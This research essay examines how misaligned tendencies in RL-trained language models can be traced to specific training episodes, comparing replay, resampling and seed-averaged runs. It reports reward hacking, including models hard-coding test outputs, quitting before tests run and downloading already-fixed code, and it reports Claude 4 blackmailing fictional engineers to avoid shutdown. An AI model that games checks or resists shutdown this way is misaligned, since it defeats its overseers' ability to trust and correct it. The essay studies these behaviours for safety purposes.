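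The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models both reliably learned to exploit. The two GPT-OSS models did so only when the prompt described the exploits. Golechha and colleagues scored the models on six misalignment tests and compared them with models given the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored significantly worse than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo, partly because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. So the runs that learned to exploit did not consistently become more broadly misaligned.

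OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more detailed search for the source of a less worrying habit, its models' mentions of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers that contained them.

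The comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured the habit. It doesn't measure how much of the habit the reward produced, because OpenAI describes no pair of training runs that differed only in that reward. The fix doesn't show this either, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

In the third case, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had spread from other training tasks, or whether it came from pretraining and later training had failed to remove it. They now think the last of these is largely responsible.

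None of these investigations traces a disposition to a single episode. To do that, an investigator would first need to decide what they wanted to learn about the disposition.

### The weights as they are

An investigator with a released model and its training records may want to know which recorded updates produced a particular tendency in the model. Replay fits this question because it keeps the later data that this model actually learned from. Resampling averages over other models that could have resulted from the same training prefix, and seed averaging includes runs in which the episode never occurred.

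Episodes that contain the same exploit can each have a replay effect near zero, so the investigator should replay training without groups of similar episodes as well as without single ones.

Replay needs an exact record, which few training systems keep, but it can work on a small scale. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of exploits in small models, reports that its reinforcement learning stage reproduces the weights bit for bit when restarted from a saved checkpoint on the same machine with the same code. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which repeats an earlier experiment on preventing exploits, warns that its training software can give different results even with fixed seeds.

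In the training code of Golechha and colleagues, each update used answers that were one update old, so the record for a replay must also include which weights generated each answer. The code also skipped the update for any group whose answers gave nothing to learn from, such as a group whose answers all earned the same reward. Removing the only successful answer from a group could therefore cancel that group's whole update.

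If the records exist, the answers don't have to be generated again, so each replay takes about a tenth of the original compute in the timings of Zhu and colleagues. The method of Ilyas and Engstrom would take three to five times the compute of a training run but would score every recorded episode at once for one measurement. A behaviour averaged over 200 test prompts is still one measurement, so it needs only one such pass. The measurement has to be differentiable, so the investigator could not use a judge's verdict on the text and would have to substitute something like the probability of a few typical bad answers.

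Liu and colleagues offer an estimate that takes less computation. For their language model, they replaced the exact curvature with an approximation that needs only vector products. Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but they and most developers train with Adam, which rescales each update.

### Preventing it in this run

Resampling is the right definition for asking whether filtering an episode would have prevented the behaviour, because a filter acts during training and the policy would then have collected its own data. Replay keeps later exploits that the changed policy might never have produced, so it can make a useful filter look useless. Seed averaging mostly averages over runs in which there was nothing to filter.

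The outcome should be an event, such as the final policy exploiting on more than half of the test problems, because "prevented" means that something did not happen. Suppose that event occurs in nine out of ten reruns with the episode and in half of the reruns without it. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% chance takes about 17 reruns on each side. If the episode came halfway through training, the reruns add up to about 17 full training runs for one episode, and far more if the effect is small. A large developer could do this for a group of episodes it had strong reasons to suspect, but not to search the whole training history.

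The experimenter also has to check that a lower exploit rate reflects more honest work, because a filter that slowed all learning would lower the rate too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* found no exploits in some of its short runs, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit.

Taken literally, an episode's influence "in this run" is its counterfactual effect under the run's own random draws, and that effect depends on the rule for reusing them. For most decisions about filters, the average effect over possible futures is more useful.

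### The next run

A developer who is about to train again wants to know whether the same recipe will produce the behaviour. The recorded episode will not recur, so neither replay nor resampling from its prefix can answer this question. The developer needs the distribution of outcomes over whole runs. To measure what a flaw in the recipe contributes, they also need a second set of runs without the flaw.

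*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses such a design. It trained Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. A control environment had every known flaw patched. The paper reports five reinforcement learning runs per condition in one setting and four in the other, because results vary between runs.

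Golechha and colleagues had two runs per model, and their results show why two runs are not enough. *Frame Colleague* and *Monitor Disruption* are two of the six misalignment tests.

| Model and seed | Average over six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
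| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two small models have similar averages, but one misbehaved on Frame Colleague far more often than the other. When the same team trained the small model again with both the documents and the prompt descriptions, the two seeds scored 44% and 71% on that test.

Even five runs support only a weak claim. If all five learned the exploit, the true rate for the recipe could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, or 22% if there were only two runs and both learned it. Each run requires training the model in full, and a comparison doubles the number of runs, so a developer of a very large model will probably have to rely on smaller models for this.

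### Creating a disposition and displaying one

An episode in which the policy cheats is a sample of what the policy already does, and it may also change what the policy does next. Searching the log for the earliest exploit finds the first recorded sign of the tendency, but does not show whether that episode changed the policy. If the checker in the two-round example had been sound, the round-one exploit would still appear in the log, but it would have received no reward and would not have changed the policy.

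Two measurements distinguish an episode that displayed an existing behaviour from one that created it. The first is how often the policy behaved this way at the checkpoint just before the episode. The second is the resampling effect of giving the episode zero weight, which keeps the episode in the record and removes only the learning from it. A high rate before the episode and an effect near zero point to display. Replay can't substitute for the second measurement, because it keeps later exploits that the episode may have caused. Replacing the episode with a fresh attempt is also the wrong intervention, because the effect of the replacement shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common. A strongly reinforcing episode late in training could therefore look like mere display.

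The first measurement takes far fewer resources than the second because it needs only saved checkpoints and a set of tests. But detecting rare behaviour takes many samples. If the policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers, an experimenter needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. A tendency may also appear only in certain contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

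The same comparison works for whole stages of training. Golechha and colleagues tested their models after training on the synthetic documents and before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the misalignment scores of the Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B models, but not those of the two smaller ones. For the two larger models, the whole final score therefore can't be attributed to the reinforcement learning episodes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a related route, in which contaminated data in supervised fine-tuning leads to exploiting in the later stage.

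Kutasov and colleagues base their conclusion about blackmail partly on the finding that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning in their experiments, including the run without their new training data. Training that rewarded blackmail should have made alignment worse. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a less favourable summary from Anthropic, in which post-training neither strengthened nor weakened the behaviour. Both versions count against reinforcement learning as the main source, but because they describe the net effect of a whole stage, they don't exclude a smaller group of episodes that pushed towards blackmail while the rest pushed the other way.

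### Repairing the deployed model

A developer may hope to repair a model by undoing one episode's effect on it. Ilyas and Engstrom name this kind of unlearning as a possible use of their method. In the two-round example, the developer could undo the first exploit in at least three ways.

| Way of undoing the first exploit | Final p |
|---|---|
| None (deployed policy) | 0.900 |
| Replay the recorded history without it | 0.803 |
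| Subtract the replay slope from the final weight | 0.705 |
| Subtract the recorded update from the final weight | 0.197 |

The last method seems to work best, but only because it removes the largest step and keeps the second step as small as it was after the first. Training without the first exploit would never produce that policy. There is no reason to expect a similar result in a large network, where thousands of later updates are computed from the changed weights.

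Replay fits here because it produces a definite candidate for the repaired model, trained on all the other episodes. In this case it also shows that removing one exploit leaves the policy exploiting four times in five, so the developer would have to remove all the exploits together. Resampling produces different models, and choosing one of them amounts to retraining. Whichever method the developer uses, the resulting model needs to be tested directly, which takes little work once the model exists.

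Developers usually repair models with further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas did equally well with 3 million tokens, 28 times less data.

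These repairs can work in fewer situations than they appear to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on situations similar to the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that corrective fine-tuning and dilution with good data made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but that the misalignment often reappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. So the measurement for a repair has to cover situations unlike those in the corrective data.

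### The policy's effect on its later data

To find out whether the policy's own behaviour steered its later training data, an investigator needs to measure the sampling channel alone. The future term measures this channel and equals the resampling effect minus the average replay effect. The size of the term depends on the choice of hybrid, so the investigator has to name the hybrid along with the result.

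Answering this question takes the most compute of the six because it requires both kinds of rerun. For a partial answer that takes less compute, the experimenter can save the policy with and without an update, give both versions the same prompts, and compare how often each exploits. The difference from one answer among 512 will usually be too small to detect, so the comparison makes more sense for all the exploits from several rounds. The comparison covers only the next round of collection, which corresponds to Rege's effect with a short window of new data.

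A policy can also affect data beyond its own training run. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and that developers then reused such answers as supervised training data. The company found many of these words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than its predecessor. Within that supervised stage, replay and resampling agree because the data are fixed in a file. But an earlier model wrote part of that file, so an analysis confined to one run would treat the creature words as if they had come from an outside source.

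### Four rival views

Replay is a reasonable stand-in when a behaviour's frequency hardly changed after the episode, which is not the case with sudden exploiting. Some researchers hold that replay is enough when training steps are small. They can cite Rege's bound for small steps and the simulated robots, on which the sampling term made no difference to Liu and colleagues' scores. Replay also takes far less compute. But a growing behaviour can widen the gap again over many rounds, and the robots trained for only two. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the pattern "need not hold universally".

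Replay is also a causal intervention, because an experimenter can carry it out by holding the later data fixed, and it answers a causal question about the recorded updates. One can argue that only resampling is causal, since a changed policy would have collected other data, and filtering out the episode could not have produced the replayed training run. Rege traces the idea to 2013 work by Bottou and colleagues on advertising systems, which stressed that replaying logged data differs from letting a system develop under an intervention. But resampling has a weakness too, since it gives the first exploit almost no credit if the policy would soon have found another.

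The view that only distributions over runs matter, which fits the work of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, is persuasive when a developer is choosing data for a future run, because an effect that appears under one seed and vanishes under the next gives them little to act on. The view is much less useful for explaining an incident, because one particular model caused the damage and an average over models that were never deployed can't explain what happened.

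The most practical objection is that the right unit is the environment or the reward flaw, not the episode. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language models, describes how the company removed exploits without tracing any episode. Some of Xiaomi's coding agents had passed tests by downloading a released version of the software that already contained the fix. Xiaomi removed such leaks and then had an agent search the environments for more. It patched whatever the agent found and repeated the search until no exploit succeeded in any environment. In a long training run, removing one episode that contains an exploit changes almost nothing, whereas correcting the reward stops every later episode from reinforcing that exploit.

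This view is mostly right about prevention. But a search that finds no exploit doesn't prove that none exists, and Xiaomi also audited its runs during training. Repairing an environment can't help a model that has already learned from it, or remove a tendency that came from pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues believe the blackmail did. Developers with hundreds of environments also need to know which one to inspect, and adding up episode effects by environment is one way to find out.

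### Opposite verdicts from one audit

In this example, the two-action policy runs for 45 rounds. In round one it uses the exploit, learns from it, and reaches p = 0.803. The developers read only the round-one transcripts, notice the exploit, and repair the checker, so exploits earn nothing from round two on. The policy stays at 0.803. An auditor has to decide whether the first episode did harm, compared with an honest attempt in its place.

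In a replay, the honest attempt and all the recorded later episodes earn 0. The policy ends at 0.100, and the effect of the exploit is +0.703. The auditor reports that the episode caused all of the learned exploiting.

With resampling, the developers find nothing wrong in round one and leave the checker alone. In 99% of such runs the policy discovers the exploit later and keeps earning reward for it. The expected final p is 0.983, so the effect of the original exploit is 0.803 − 0.983 = −0.180. The auditor reports that the episode protected the model by exposing the flaw early.

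Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the update's effect on the weights and the second measures the event's effect on the project. If the auditor instead resamples with zero weight, the exploit remains in the transcripts, the developers still repair the checker, and the effect is +0.703 again. An audit that gives only "the influence of episode 1", without specifying which effect it measured, could therefore be used to justify either disciplinary action or thanks.

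### What an attribution report should state

Rege's three choices, the unit, the rule for later data and the target, leave out the randomness that the experimenter averaged over. With that added, a report should state four things:

1. The intervention: which episodes the experimenter changed, and whether they gave them zero weight, deleted them before computing the advantages, replaced them or changed their reward.
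2. The future semantics: whether the later data stayed as recorded or came from the changed policy, for how many rounds, and whether task schedulers, graders and people could respond. A replay should also specify whether it recomputed the action probabilities.
3. The randomness: what the runs shared, what the experimenter drew afresh, and how many runs there were on each side.
4. The target: the measurement, the test situations and the checkpoint.

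A report of an episode's influence should state the checkpoint, which is easy to overlook. Golechha and colleagues mostly tested one they picked by hand from just after exploiting peaked, and it need not behave like the final policy. The report should also give the direction of subtraction, which differs between papers.

A complete statement can be short, as in this invented example: "We gave zero weight to 40 exploiting answers from round 212, kept everything else up to that round the same, and let the policy collect new data for the remaining 88 rounds. We did 20 runs with the answers and 20 without, using the same prompt order. The final policy special-cased the tests on 41% of held-out problems when trained with the answers and 33% when trained without them, an effect of +8 percentage points with a standard error of 2."

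| Question | Definition that fits | Why the others fail | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recorded updates wrote the tendency into these weights? | Replay, for groups as well as single episodes | They describe other models | Full records, and about a tenth of a training run per replay |
| Would filtering the episode have prevented it in this run? | Resampling, with a yes-or-no outcome | Replay keeps exploits that the filter might have prevented, and seed averaging includes runs with nothing to filter | Tens of partial training runs, or many more for a small effect |
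| Will the same recipe produce it again? | Distribution over seeds, with and without the suspected flaw | The recorded episode will not recur | At least five full runs per recipe for even a rough answer |
| Did the episode create the disposition or display it? | Rate at the checkpoint before the episode, plus resampling with zero weight | Replay keeps later exploits, and seed averaging loses the episode | Cheap for the first part, as expensive as prevention for the second |
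| Can undoing the episode repair the deployed model? | Replay without the whole group, then direct tests | They lead to newly trained models | One replay per candidate, plus broad testing |
| Did the policy's behaviour steer its later data? | Resampling minus average replay, with the hybrid stated | Each alone leaves the sampling channel out or mixes it with the optimization channel | Both kinds of rerun, or a cheap comparison over one round |
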